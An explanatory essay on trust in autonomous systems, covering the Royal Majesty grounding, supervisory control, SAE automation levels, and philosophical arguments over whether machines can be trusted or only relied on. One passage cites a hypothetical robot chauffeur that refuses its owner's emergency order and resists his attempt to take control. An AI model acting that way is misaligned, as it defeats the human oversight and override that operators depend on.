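# Trust in autonomous systems: what it is, whether it can be regulated, and how explanations affect operators' reliance

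## Operators, automated vehicles and the problem of relying on them

Research on trust in autonomous systems asks how far people rely on systems that sense, decide and act with little human direction, and how far they should. It belongs to human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies people working with machines. Much of the older evidence comes from process plants, aircraft and ships. Road vehicles are now the main example because ordinary drivers, who lack a pilot's training, share the driving with software. Operators, the people who supervise such a system or must be ready to take over from it, face much the same difficulty in all these settings. The system seldom fails, and its failures are hard to foresee. Operators may miss a failure if they rely on the system too much, but they lose any safety or convenience it offers if they rely on it too little.

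*Trust in automation* (2004), a research review by Lee and See, gives an example of each error. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket. Its officers believed it was 17 miles away. Nobody was injured, but the grounding cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. Lee and See wrote that the ship drifted off course for 24 hours, but the clock times in the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), show that it did so for more than 33.

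About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading and doesn't correct for wind or current. It signalled the change only with a one-second alarm and very small letters on a screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check whether GPS data were valid, so it kept steering by the estimates while wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest.

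Two of the crew's checks could not have caught this. The autopilot had an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres, but both now came from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed. The officers also plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they used coordinates from the GPS. A separate radio navigation receiver showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, but the second officer, who had the last watch, did not consult it. That evening his lookouts reported red lights off the port side and later blue and white water ahead, and he acknowledged the reports but did not act on them.

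The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause. It also listed poor training by the cruise line, deficient design and procedures, and the second officer's inaction, so misplaced trust was only part of the cause. The investigators thought the officers may have stopped using a second source of position because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years. That good record was not evidence of whether a cable had come loose.

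Lee and See also give an opposite example, in which some operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so undermined the benefit the controllers could have brought. They took it from the work of Shoshana Zuboff, whose research covered three paper mills among other workplaces, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*. Her earlier fieldwork says more about why people refuse such help. Zuboff (1981), in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, described a bank that installed a system to do routine credit calculations for its analysts. Six months later, none of the twenty analysts had used it. They saw it as an intrusion on the part of the job that required thought. A data analyst at another large bank did use her system but doubted its arithmetic and reworked most calculations by hand, which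 almost doubled the time a report took. Only her case is clearly one of low trust, since the credit analysts might have thought their system accurate and still not wanted to use it.

### Watching a machine that works

On the *Royal Majesty*, the autopilot steered while the officers watched. Engineers call this division of work supervisory control, in which the machine acts and a person monitors it and intervenes when something goes wrong. Bainbridge's (1983) *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on process plants and flight decks, explained why the person's job is harder than it sounds. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to replace the operator with automation, then leave that same person the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over from it.

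Limited attention makes it hard for people to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that found even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator whose equipment has run acceptably for a long time will not be looking for that. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Twelve years after Bainbridge's paper, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did nearly the same thing when they copied coordinates every hour from a screen that also displayed the warning letters.

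Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. If the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more variables, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and the computer may be there because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge concluded that where people must monitor the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a rate they can follow, even if that makes it somewhat less technically efficient.

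Manual skill decays without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may be out of practice when they have to take over. An operator who must step in at once also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Takeovers happen mostly when something is wrong, so they require more skill than normal operation.

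She recommended practice, either through a spell of hands-on control in every shift or through simulator training. Perhaps the greatest investment in training should go to the most reliable systems, because their operators get the least experience of trouble. These remedies depend on an employer who can organise the practice, and the owner of a private car may not have one. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later commentary on her paper, treats human variability as an indispensable asset, without which few of the usual human factors solutions would work, so the paper should not be read as showing that people are merely the weak part of the system.

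### Who must watch the road

Bainbridge's problem affects drivers to different degrees, depending on how the driver and the car share the work. The usual scale for describing this split comes from SAE, the Society of Automotive Engineers, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5.

| SAE level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | The driver | Collision warning |
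| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | The driver, all the time | Tesla's Autopilot |
| 3 | Does all the driving in limited conditions | The system, but the user must take over on request | A few private car models, with limits on speed or area |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions, with no need for a takeover | The system | Robotaxis in cities such as San Francisco and Wuhan |
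| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | The system | None |

The entries for Levels 3 and 4 follow *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, by Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, which surveys work up to 2024. At that time, very few Level 3 models were legal, some of them only at speeds up to 95 km/h, and no private vehicle was licensed to drive itself at Level 4 or 5 on public roads. Robotaxis operated only in particular urban areas. Most of the systems that companies advertised as "autonomous" were Level 2 or 3.

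The important boundary lies between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the car offers driver assistance, and the driver remains responsible for watching the road however well the car steers. From Level 3, the car does automated driving and the driver may look away. The two levels can feel alike from the driver's seat. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance on the safety of automated vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf mention truck drivers who used Level 2 features as though they were Level 3 and had lapses of attention as a result.

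The driver of a Level 2 car is in much the same position as the ship's officer but has less time to act. The car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road, and the better the car performs, the less the driver has to do. Bloomfield and colleagues question whether an average driver can stay vigilant under these conditions.

At Level 3 the person becomes a fallback user. They don't have to watch the road, so they depend more narrowly on the car detecting that it is nearing its limits and requesting a takeover early enough. The research that Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed suggests that 8 to 10 seconds is enough for a driver to take over comfortably. Control-room operators gave themselves a quarter of an hour or more. The tasks are very different, and a road scene is quicker to read than a chemical plant, but a driver who can comfortably resume steering may still not understand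 why the car requested the takeover.

Safety drivers sit in test vehicles as the last defence against the software's mistakes. They may become less effective as testing goes on, for two reasons. If the car is acceptably safe, they rarely have to act, so they become less vigilant and come to expect apparent hazards to be false alarms. Their job also gets harder as the car improves, because engineers correct the faults that safety drivers report, and the faults that remain tend to be those that a person finds hard to notice or deal with.

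Some robotaxi services also employ remote supervisors, who step in when a vehicle needs help. They have to trust both the vehicle's driving and the picture it transmits. Passengers, who have nothing to supervise, mostly decide before the journey, when they choose whether to get in. They rely far more on reputation and past rides than on anything they could check from the back seat.

These roles also bear on the difference between "automation" and "autonomy", terms that writers use inconsistently. Lee and See define automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, which covers everything from cruise control to a robotaxi. Dong and colleagues reserve "autonomous" for Levels 4 and 5, where the system replaces all the human driving functions. They also observe that autonomy is relational, so calling something autonomous requires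 specifying what it is independent of. A robotaxi that still needs a remote driver when it gets stuck is independent of its passenger but not of the company that runs it.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Parasuraman and Riley gave the two errors their standard names in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, as on the *Royal Majesty*, and it can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, as in the paper mills. Both terms describe behaviour, and neither implies that the operator alone is at fault. The paper also defines abuse, which occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

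Operators often have good reason for disuse. Parasuraman and Riley attributed much of it to false alarms, which become more common when designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a collision warning detects 99 per cent of real hazards and sounds wrongly in only 1 per cent of harmless situations. If one situation in a thousand is a real hazard, the driver will hear about ten false warnings for every true one. The driver may reasonably learn to ignore the device, but will then probably ignore the true warning too. A designer can reduce false alarms by raising the warning threshold, but the system will then miss more hazards.

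Automation bias is narrower than misuse. Bloomfield and colleagues use the term for cases where people do worse at a task with a supporting technology than they would have without it. Their example is a driver who misses an obstacle because the car gave no alert, but who would have seen it in a car without the system. The definition requires a comparison with unaided performance, so a crash with automation engaged is not enough to show the bias. The usual explanation is complacency, but Bloomfield and colleagues also cite a health informatics study in which operators remained prone to automation-induced errors even if they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and reported that they did not trust the system. If that finding is sound, lowering trust will not always prevent overreliance.

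Reliance is also a matter of degree. Lee and See describe it as a choice between engaging the automation and disengaging it, and concede that this is a simplification. The analyst who used her system and then recalculated its output relied on it partly. A Level 2 driver who lets the car steer but keeps watching also relies partly on the automation.

Trust helps guide such choices. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, but people disagree about what trust is and whether a machine is the kind of thing a person can properly trust. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a convincing map of their ship's position, but nothing on it indicated that the position had become an estimate. A practical question is whether a system that explained what it was doing, and how likely it was to be right, would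 lead operators to rely on it and step in at the right times. Governments can set rules for alarms, advertising and driver training, but whether they can regulate trust itself, or only the conditions under which people form it, is a legal question.

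## What it means to trust a machine

The credit analysts Zuboff described did not use their new system. A researcher who defines trust as behaviour would have to conclude that they distrusted it, while one who defines trust as an attitude would first need to ask what they thought of it. The definition matters just as much in a driving experiment, where the easiest thing to record is whether someone keeps the automation switched on.

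### Willingness, attitude or behaviour

Research on automation took much of its idea of trust from research on workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) wanted to explain why one person in an organisation trusts another. They defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". This willingness must rest on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. This was the most widely used definition of trust when Lee and See wrote their review.

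The definition requires the other party to appear to act with volition, a condition that is hard to apply to machines. Mayer and colleagues gave the example of a farmer who plants a crop and may lose it to drought. The farmer takes a chance on the weather but does not trust it, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. A car that chooses when to change lanes looks more like a party than the weather does, but philosophers dispute whether people can properly trust it.

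In the same paper, Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust, which is a willingness to take a risk, from actually taking it. They proposed that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive, and take the risk if their trust is greater. The outcome then changes their view of the other party, and so affects how much they trust it next time. Mayer and colleagues had no experiment to support this theory, and they warned that its propositions might not hold outside organisations.

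Lee and See define trust as an attitude and do not require the trusted agent to have volition. The agent expected to help can be a person or a piece of automation, provided that it actively does something on the trusting person's behalf. They sort out the older definitions with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

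| Step | Example in a car that can steer itself | Who places trust here |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The driver thinks the car keeps its lane well on motorways | Nobody in this comparison; beliefs underlie trust |
| Attitude | The driver feels comfortable about leaving the steering to it | Lee and See |
| Intention | The driver means to switch it on after the next junction | Mayer and colleagues, as Lee and See classify them |
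| Behaviour | The driver switches it on and lets it steer | Researchers who infer trust from use |

Operators may trust a system and intend to use it, yet not use it because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Their workload and their confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it. A researcher who treats reliance as trust cannot separate the effect of trust from the effects of these other factors.

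Lee and See may be wrong to place Mayer and colleagues' definition at the intention step. The 1995 paper calls the willingness to be vulnerable an attitude, and someone can be willing to lend a friend money without planning to lend any. The two definitions are therefore closer than the table suggests. They differ more in what the attitude is about, which is the person's own exposure to harm for Mayer and colleagues and the help the agent will give for Lee and See.

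Few researchers now argue openly that trust is behaviour, but some assume it when they choose what to measure. Baltes, Speith and colleagues found in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) that software engineering articles rarely define trust, and that some treat a high acceptance rate for AI-generated code as trust. But acceptance also depends on time pressure, the task and the consequences of a mistake. Many developers use AI assistants even though they distrust their accuracy, so using an assistant is not the same as trusting it.

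Behaviour can still be evidence of trust. According to *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024), taking work back from an automated system may show that people trust it less, provided they can replace it or have enough spare attention to supervise it, but only an analysis of the whole situation can justify that conclusion. The paper also distinguishes using an automatic system from working alongside an autonomous one. In the second case, the person may never hand over a task, so the researchers also asked people to report their trust.

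### Three drivers

The definitions give different answers about three imaginary drivers who own the same car, which has a Level 2 system.

The first driver thinks highly of the system but steers by hand because she enjoys driving. A behavioural definition would wrongly record a lack of trust. Lee and See's definition correctly counts her as trusting, because she has the attitude even though her pleasure in driving keeps it from becoming an intention. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on what "willingness" means. If it means an intention, she does not trust the car, because she has no plan to let it steer. But they wrote that a person need not risk anything in order to trust. This fits better with a reading on which she does trust the car, because she is willing to be vulnerable to it and just doesn't want to be driven.

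The second driver distrusts the system but switches it on because he is too tired to steer. The behavioural definition is wrong again, because it implies that he trusts the system. Under Lee and See's definition, he can rely on a car he distrusts, because something other than trust produced the behaviour. Mayer and colleagues' definition also works, but only if all of it is applied. He is in a sense willing to be vulnerable, but he does not expect the car to drive well, which the definition also requires. Mayer and colleagues also noted that people may cooperate without trust when they have no alternative.

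His case is less clear if he thinks the car steers badly but better than he does when half asleep. He expects some help from it, so it would be more accurate to say he trusts it a little. Either way, he is misusing the system, because a Level 2 car needs a driver who is alert enough to watch the road.

The third driver has never thought about whether the system might fail. It was on when she collected the car, and she has left it on. By the behavioural definition, she trusts it as much as a driver who has considered the danger and accepted it. Mayer and colleagues would say she doesn't trust it at all, because trust requires a person to recognise the risk. They took this point from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished trust from confidence. People who leave home every morning without a weapon, and never consider taking one, have confidence, but they trust only if they see an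 alternative and choose to accept the chance of disappointment.

Lee and See's definition does not settle her case. It requires her to be in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, which she certainly is, but it does not require her to notice. She probably has an unspoken expectation that the car will stay in its lane, but it is debatable whether that amounts to an attitude.

Treating reliance as trust therefore misdescribes the first two drivers and hides what is unusual about the third. The attitude definition describes the first two correctly, which is a good reason to prefer it in research on operators. Drivers like the third may be common, though, and they are hard to study because a questionnaire about trust might prompt such a driver to consider the risk for the first time, producing the attitude the researcher wanted to record.

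### What gives people grounds for trust

Mayer and colleagues identified three qualities that lead one person to trust another. Ability means skill in a particular domain, so an employee may trust a colleague with an analysis but not with an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. Trust depends on how that person sees these qualities, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine it.

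They did not think predictability was enough for trust. A manager who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, but that gives them no reason to bring it. A driver who knows that a car brakes for no reason under the same bridge every morning can predict the braking, and may switch the system off because of it.

Lee and See adapted the three qualities to automation as performance, process and purpose, terms that Lee and Moray had used in a 1992 study. Performance is what the automation does, including its past record. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. A driver might trust lane keeping because it has worked for a year, because she knows that it follows painted lines, or because the manufacturer recommends it for motorways. Only knowing that it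 follows painted lines would lead her to expect problems at roadworks where the paint is missing.

Ability corresponds closely to performance, but the other two pairs match less well. An algorithm can be consistent, but it has no principles to keep. Purpose takes the place of benevolence, although a designer's intention for a product is not the same as goodwill towards the buyer. A driver who asks whether a car "wants" to protect her is asking about the manufacturer, which may want its customers to arrive safely and also want to sell cars. Mayer and colleagues excluded the profit motive from benevolence.

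The same division appears in robotics. In *Trust*, Law and Scheutz (2019) surveyed experiments on human-robot interaction from 2018 and 2019 and divided trust into performance-based and relation-based kinds. Roughly, the first concerns whether a robot does its job well, and the second concerns the robot as a social partner. They also examined whether each paper's definition, research question and measure concerned the same kind of trust. A study could, for example, define trust as a relationship but measure only whether people thought the robot competent.

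People can reason from one of Lee and See's three grounds for trust to another. They may infer from a system's good record that its method is sound, and from this that it will work in similar conditions. If what they then observe conflicts with these inferences, their trust falls. Studies of human relationships indicate that trust can be quite stable when it has several grounds and volatile when it has only one. Lee and See thought this might explain why trust in automation sometimes survives failures and sometimes collapses, but they were extrapolating from people to machines.

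The officers of the *Royal Majesty* knew plenty about the GPS's performance from its good record. They also needed to know about its process, in particular that the receiver would go on showing a position after it lost its signal. They kept trusting the GPS because its performance still looked normal after the failure.

### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Two drivers with the same information about a car may trust it to different degrees. Hoff and Bashir reviewed 101 experimental papers from January 2002 to June 2013. They explained such differences by dividing trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances of a particular use. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, first from its reputation and their experience with similar systems, and then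 from using it.

A driver hires an unfamiliar car with driver assistance. She may generally like new technology, which affects her dispositional trust. Heavy rain may lower her situational trust, making her less ready to use the system that evening. She has also read good reviews of the system, but after an hour she has watched it handle three bends badly. Both the reviews and the bends affect her learned trust, but the bends are better evidence about the car.

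*Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, 2017) summarised the framework by linking situational trust to external factors, such as the type of task, and dispositional trust to internal ones, such as age and culture. This division is helpful but a little too neat. The second driver's tiredness is internal, but it will pass after a night's sleep, so it fits his situation better than his disposition.

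The evidence that Lee and See reviewed does not clearly show that people with high dispositional trust are more likely to misuse automation. In a 1993 experiment, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the comparison group detected 18.7 per cent. Research on trust between people has similarly found that those who trust readily are no more gullible than others and may judge trustworthiness better. Lee and See suggested that such people may adjust their trust more easily, but presented this as a possibility for further study.

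Disposition should also matter less as people learn about a system. Between people, a general tendency to trust has the most influence when the situation is ambiguous, and its influence fades as the relationship develops. If the same holds for cars, a test with first-time users will reveal more about their dispositions than a test with people who have owned the car for a year. Experience can also affect trust across a whole occupation. In a 1996 study, pilots, who were accustomed to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did.

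Researchers can use the layers to sort the influences on trust, but they cannot tell from a single trust rating how much each layer contributed. A low score might come from a cautious person, a wet road or a bad experience with the car. A better display could help with the bad experience but would probably do little about the person's caution.

### Trusting as a continuing process

The idea of learned trust implies that trust changes with use. In *The Dynamics of Trust in Cyberdomains*, Hoffman, Lee and colleagues (2009) went further and proposed thinking of trust as a verb. In their view, "trusting" covers a family of relations between a person and a machine, which shift as events occur and which people have to maintain.

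People sometimes trust a machine by default. Novices may assume computers are infallible, so they begin with a faith that Zuboff's operators reached only after trial and error and then some understanding of the technology. Urgency can have the same effect, because a person with no time to check a machine's output may have to treat it as correct. Hoffman and colleagues call this "swift trust". With experience, people may move to contingent trust, which depends on the circumstances. A driver might accept the car's steering on a dry motorway but not in snow. Another driver might trust the car's speed control but never its steering, an example of the specificity that Lee and See thought appropriate trust needs.

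Negative trust, which the essay calls "antitrust", is a firm expectation of trouble. When researchers asked expert weather forecasters whether they trusted their technology, they often replied at once, "Never!" They were certain that it would at some point fail, frustrate them and force them to work around the problem. Like the tired driver, they still used a machine they said they distrusted, but only the forecasters had planned for its failures.

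Hoffman and colleagues also ask whether trust or distrust is justified. Beginners may need help to move from unjustified trust to justified distrust. Experienced people can become jaded and may need information that moves them toward justified trust. The essay is not entirely consistent, because it equates antitrust with unjustified mistrust at one point. The forecasters' suspicion seems to have come from long experience with their equipment, so at least some of it was probably justified.

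"Justified" can also mean two things. Baltes and colleagues report that philosophers call trust justified if it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if it matches how trustworthy the other party is. A driver who trusts a car to the right degree by luck has well-grounded trust without justification. The GPS's long record gave the *Royal Majesty*'s officers some justification for trusting it, but their trust was not well-grounded once the cable came loose.

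Reliance affects what people can learn, and this makes trust hard to correct. Hoffman and colleagues point out that an operator can sometimes observe automation's performance only while relying on it. They also describe a threshold effect, in which people's trust rises or falls without changing their reliance, until at some point they start or stop relying on the automation. Suppose a driver turns off lane keeping after two bad experiences, and a software update then fixes the fault. She will get no evidence of the improvement from her own driving. A recording of her behaviour would show no change, even if she was gradually becoming more willing to try lane keeping again.

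Mayer and colleagues saw a similar problem between people. An employee may have to make herself vulnerable to a manager before she can find out how the manager will respond. In both cases, someone has to take a risk to learn whether the risk was reasonable.

In *An Integrated Model of Macrocognitive Work and Trust in Automation* (2013), Hoffman tried to show how this exploration fits into skilled work. In his model, a worker does four things in parallel: makes sense of the world, makes sense of the technology, revises plans for the task and revises how to use the technology. Questions of trust arise between the first two activities, as when a forecaster sees a strange patch on the radar and has to decide whether it shows something in the sky or comes from the instrument. Questions of reliance arise between the last two, when the forecaster decides whether to change the forecast or use the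 equipment differently.

Hoffman applied the model to earlier records of how expert forecasters reasoned. He found many cases in which they worked to understand their tools, especially the weather radar. Justified mistrust of the technology sometimes led them to make major changes to their plans. Attention to the equipment did not seem to distract them from the weather, though Hoffman called this a hypothesis that deserved further study. The evidence is limited because he was applying his own model to existing records and did not count how often these patterns occurred.

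If trusting is a continuing process, a single measurement can mislead. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) reports that Hoffman and other colleagues later criticised existing trust scales for treating trust as static, and recommended measuring it several times. Two drivers might give the same rating even though one has tested the car for months and the other has just collected it.

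It is unclear how far the forecasters' habits would carry over to driving. Actively exploring a machine's limits is probably the best way to learn when to rely on it, and drivers can do some of this by noticing which roads and weather give the car trouble. But a forecaster who doubts the radar can usually check other data before issuing a forecast, while a driver who is finding out how sharp a bend the car can manage may have only a second or two to take over.

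## Whether machines can be trusted or only relied on

The weather forecasters who said they never trusted their equipment still used it. They were no doubt annoyed when it failed, but few would have said it had betrayed them. Many philosophers think that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) drew the distinction behind this view, although it was about trust between people. In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his habits when they set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, so Baier defined trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

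People often trust someone and rely on them at the same time. A shopper may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed. If the shopper loses that trust, he may still have to buy food there. Philosophers call reliance without trust "mere reliance". Researchers who study operators use "reliance" for behaviour, such as leaving a machine to work unchecked, but the philosophers' term can also include expecting it to work.

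Applied to machines, the argument runs as follows:

1. Trust leaves a person open to betrayal, but mere reliance leaves them open only to disappointment.
2. Only something capable of goodwill or commitments can betray anyone.
3. Machines are capable of neither.
4. Therefore people can merely rely on machines and cannot trust them.

Premise 2 mentions commitments because many philosophers came to think that goodwill was too narrow a basis for trust. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* recounts Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor for their professionalism and expect no goodwill. Katherine Hawley proposed commitment instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of someone who counts on an acquaintance to provide lunch. This is only reliance if the acquaintance has made no commitment, but if the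 two enjoy eating together regularly and have talked about the next day's plans, the one who goes hungry may reasonably feel betrayed.

The word "cannot" in the conclusion is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody ever trusts a machine, which seems false, because a passenger might believe that a car cares about her and feel betrayed when it brakes for no reason. It could also mean that such trust is always a mistake, which is the most the premises can show. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, argues that people do trust a ladder to hold their weight but shouldn't.

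### Ryan's case against "trustworthy AI"

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission proposed that AI technology itself should be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan (2020) rejected this proposal in *In AI We Trust*, using the argument from betrayal. He limited his argument to systems built for specific tasks, such as self-driving car software.

Ryan divides trust between people into five components: confidence that the other party will do something, belief in their competence, vulnerability to them, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief about their motive. He accepts that AI can meet the first three. For example, a passenger can be confident in a self-driving car, believe it is competent to drive, and be physically vulnerable to it.

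He thinks AI does not meet the condition that a trusted party must be capable of betrayal. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagined a future car with a robot chauffeur. In the example, Tavani needs to get his wife to hospital and tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and resists when he tries to take control. Tavani feels let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming did not leave it free to act differently.

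Ryan argues that AI also lacks the motives trust requires. Some accounts of trust require the trusted party to care that someone is counting on them, which he says AI cannot do because it feels nothing. Others require a party that people can hold responsible and blame, which he thinks AI is not. Machines can satisfy only what he calls the rational account, which treats trust as a prediction about what the other party will do, and he denies that this is trust. For example, female staff can rely on a sexist employer who treats them well only because he fears legal sanctions, but he is not trustworthy.

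The employer example shows how trust and reliance differ between people, but it does less to settle whether machines can be trusted. Part of what makes the employer untrustworthy is what he would do without the sanctions, and someone who treats trust as prediction can take that into account. A car, unlike the employer, has no hidden contempt for the people who depend on it. Ryan would probably classify the attitude that Lee and See define, an expectation of help under uncertainty, as reliance. He would therefore object to researchers calling what they study in drivers "trust", but his argument does not show that drivers lack the attitude.

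### Betrayal by a rope or a road

Nguyen agrees that betrayal is a sign of trust but rejects premise 2. He describes a form of trust that people can have towards objects, in addition to the kind they have towards one another. It is "an attitude of not questioning that X will P", where X is the thing and P is what it is supposed to do. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept at once that the thing will work and to deflect doubts about accepting it. Strong enough evidence can still overcome both dispositions.

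A novice climber relies completely on the rope but keeps worrying about it. In one training method, climbers practise falling until it bores them, after which they stop thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb. Nguyen describes the reverse happening to him after another driver lost control and hit his car head-on. He relied on other drivers as much as before, and his opinion of them had not changed, but he could no longer stop questioning what they would do. This is one man's recollection, but it describes a loss that would not have shown up in a record of his driving or in his answers to a question about his beliefs.

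His explanation of betrayal begins with the body. People act efficiently only if they can take their hands and memory for granted, and they feel betrayed when these fail. They extend the same attitude to tools that become part of how they act. A person is annoyed when her shelf collapses, but she reacts much more sharply when the steering on her car suddenly breaks.

However, Nguyen does not claim that broken steering deserves moral criticism, so a defender of the original argument could reply that premise 1 was always about moral betrayal. That reply saves the argument, but the argument then rules out only one kind of trust in machines.

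The idea of the unquestioning attitude is useful for studying operators because they so often should not have it. A Level 2 driver is supposed to keep questioning the steering, so she should not trust it in this sense, however good it is. Knowing that a system can fail is not enough to prevent such trust. Nguyen gives the example of a memory researcher who studies how unreliable memory is but never doubts her own memory of breakfast. Similarly, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have known that GPS receivers fail and still have trusted theirs, as long as they did not question the position on the screen.

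Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further and treats trust as a basic stance that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. On this view, people trust objects and their surroundings as well as one another, and trust is not reliance with goodwill or commitment added. If this is right, premise 1 of the argument is wrong, because it defines trust by what it adds to reliance. But the view fits trust in the ground we walk on better than trust in a new car, because a buyer can already form justified beliefs about cars and should probably do so before letting one steer.

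Ordinary speech also counts against the argument. In *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to their commentators, Simion and Kelp point out that people say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one that has not passed a safety test for years. Anyone who thinks trust requires the possibility of betrayal, and that cars cannot betray, has to explain why so many people are mistaken. Ryan's explanation is that people tend to treat machines as though they were human. But people can distrust a car's brakes without imagining that the car has a mind, so his explanation does not cover the neighbour's car.

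### Obligations without feelings

Simion and Kelp also try to show that a machine can be trustworthy without goodwill. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, a later discussion of their theory, they define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations and derive a machine's obligations from its functions. Some functions come from what its designers intended, and others from a history of successful performance. A lane-keeping system has both kinds of function if its designers meant it to hold the lane and it has long done so successfully. It is as trustworthy as possible if it is strongly disposed to fulfil the obligations that come from both. Goodwill would enhance its trustworthiness but is not required.

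This challenges premise 3, since an obligation could take the place of a commitment. However, it is hard to show that having a function creates an obligation. A stopped clock fails to perform its function, but it would be odd to say that it had wronged anyone who missed a train.

Two earlier philosophers left room for trust in machines in other ways. Mariarosaria Taddeo proposed a model of trust in artificial agents in 2010. Ryan cites her as saying that such agents have no emotions or psychological attitudes and act on criteria set during their design. She evidently did not think this ruled out every kind of trust. Mark Coeckelbergh accepted that artefacts do not meet the usual criteria for trust, but thought they could still contribute to "quasi trust" because they appear to people as something like other social beings. Ryan reports that, for Coeckelbergh, the important thing is whether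 the person believes the machine can be trusted.

Ryan replies that quasi trust is simply misplaced trust and may deceive people about what AI can do. Coeckelbergh's idea plausibly describes how people respond to a car with a friendly voice, but it doesn't justify that response, because a designer can add the same voice to a car that drives badly.

### Trust in the people behind the car

Some philosophers accept all the premises and explain everyday talk of trusting machines differently. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats "I trust my car" as a metaphor for trust in the people who design or use it. Sanford Goldberg similarly holds that someone who feels betrayed by a broken phone is really blaming its maker.

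Nickel's *Trust in engineering* describes this indirect relationship in more detail. People depend directly on a technology, and engineers stand behind it much as the author and director of a play stay offstage but take most of the criticism. Accidents reveal whom people were trusting. After the Quebec Bridge collapsed in 1907, the public lost confidence in Theodore Cooper, its consulting engineer, and in engineers generally. More recent failures, such as the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the bridge collapse in Genoa, seem to have made people distrust companies and government oversight bodies, sometimes instead of engineers.

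Baier analysed trust as a relation with three parts, in which one person entrusts something they value to another, who usually has some discretion over how to look after it. A robotaxi passenger trusts several parties with her safety. The manufacturer decides how the software should behave, the operating company decides whether the car is fit to go out in fog, and the regulator decides whether to license the service.

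Nickel finds two problems with reducing trust in automation to trust in its makers. The first is that passengers in an automated car do not rely on the engineer for the particular manoeuvre the car is making. The second is that the same account applies to buses and bannisters, so it identifies nothing distinctive about automation. Nguyen adds that a climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know what has happened to that rope, which she cannot infer from the manufacturer's good intentions. He also points out that the makers of machine-learning systems often do not understand how those systems work internally.

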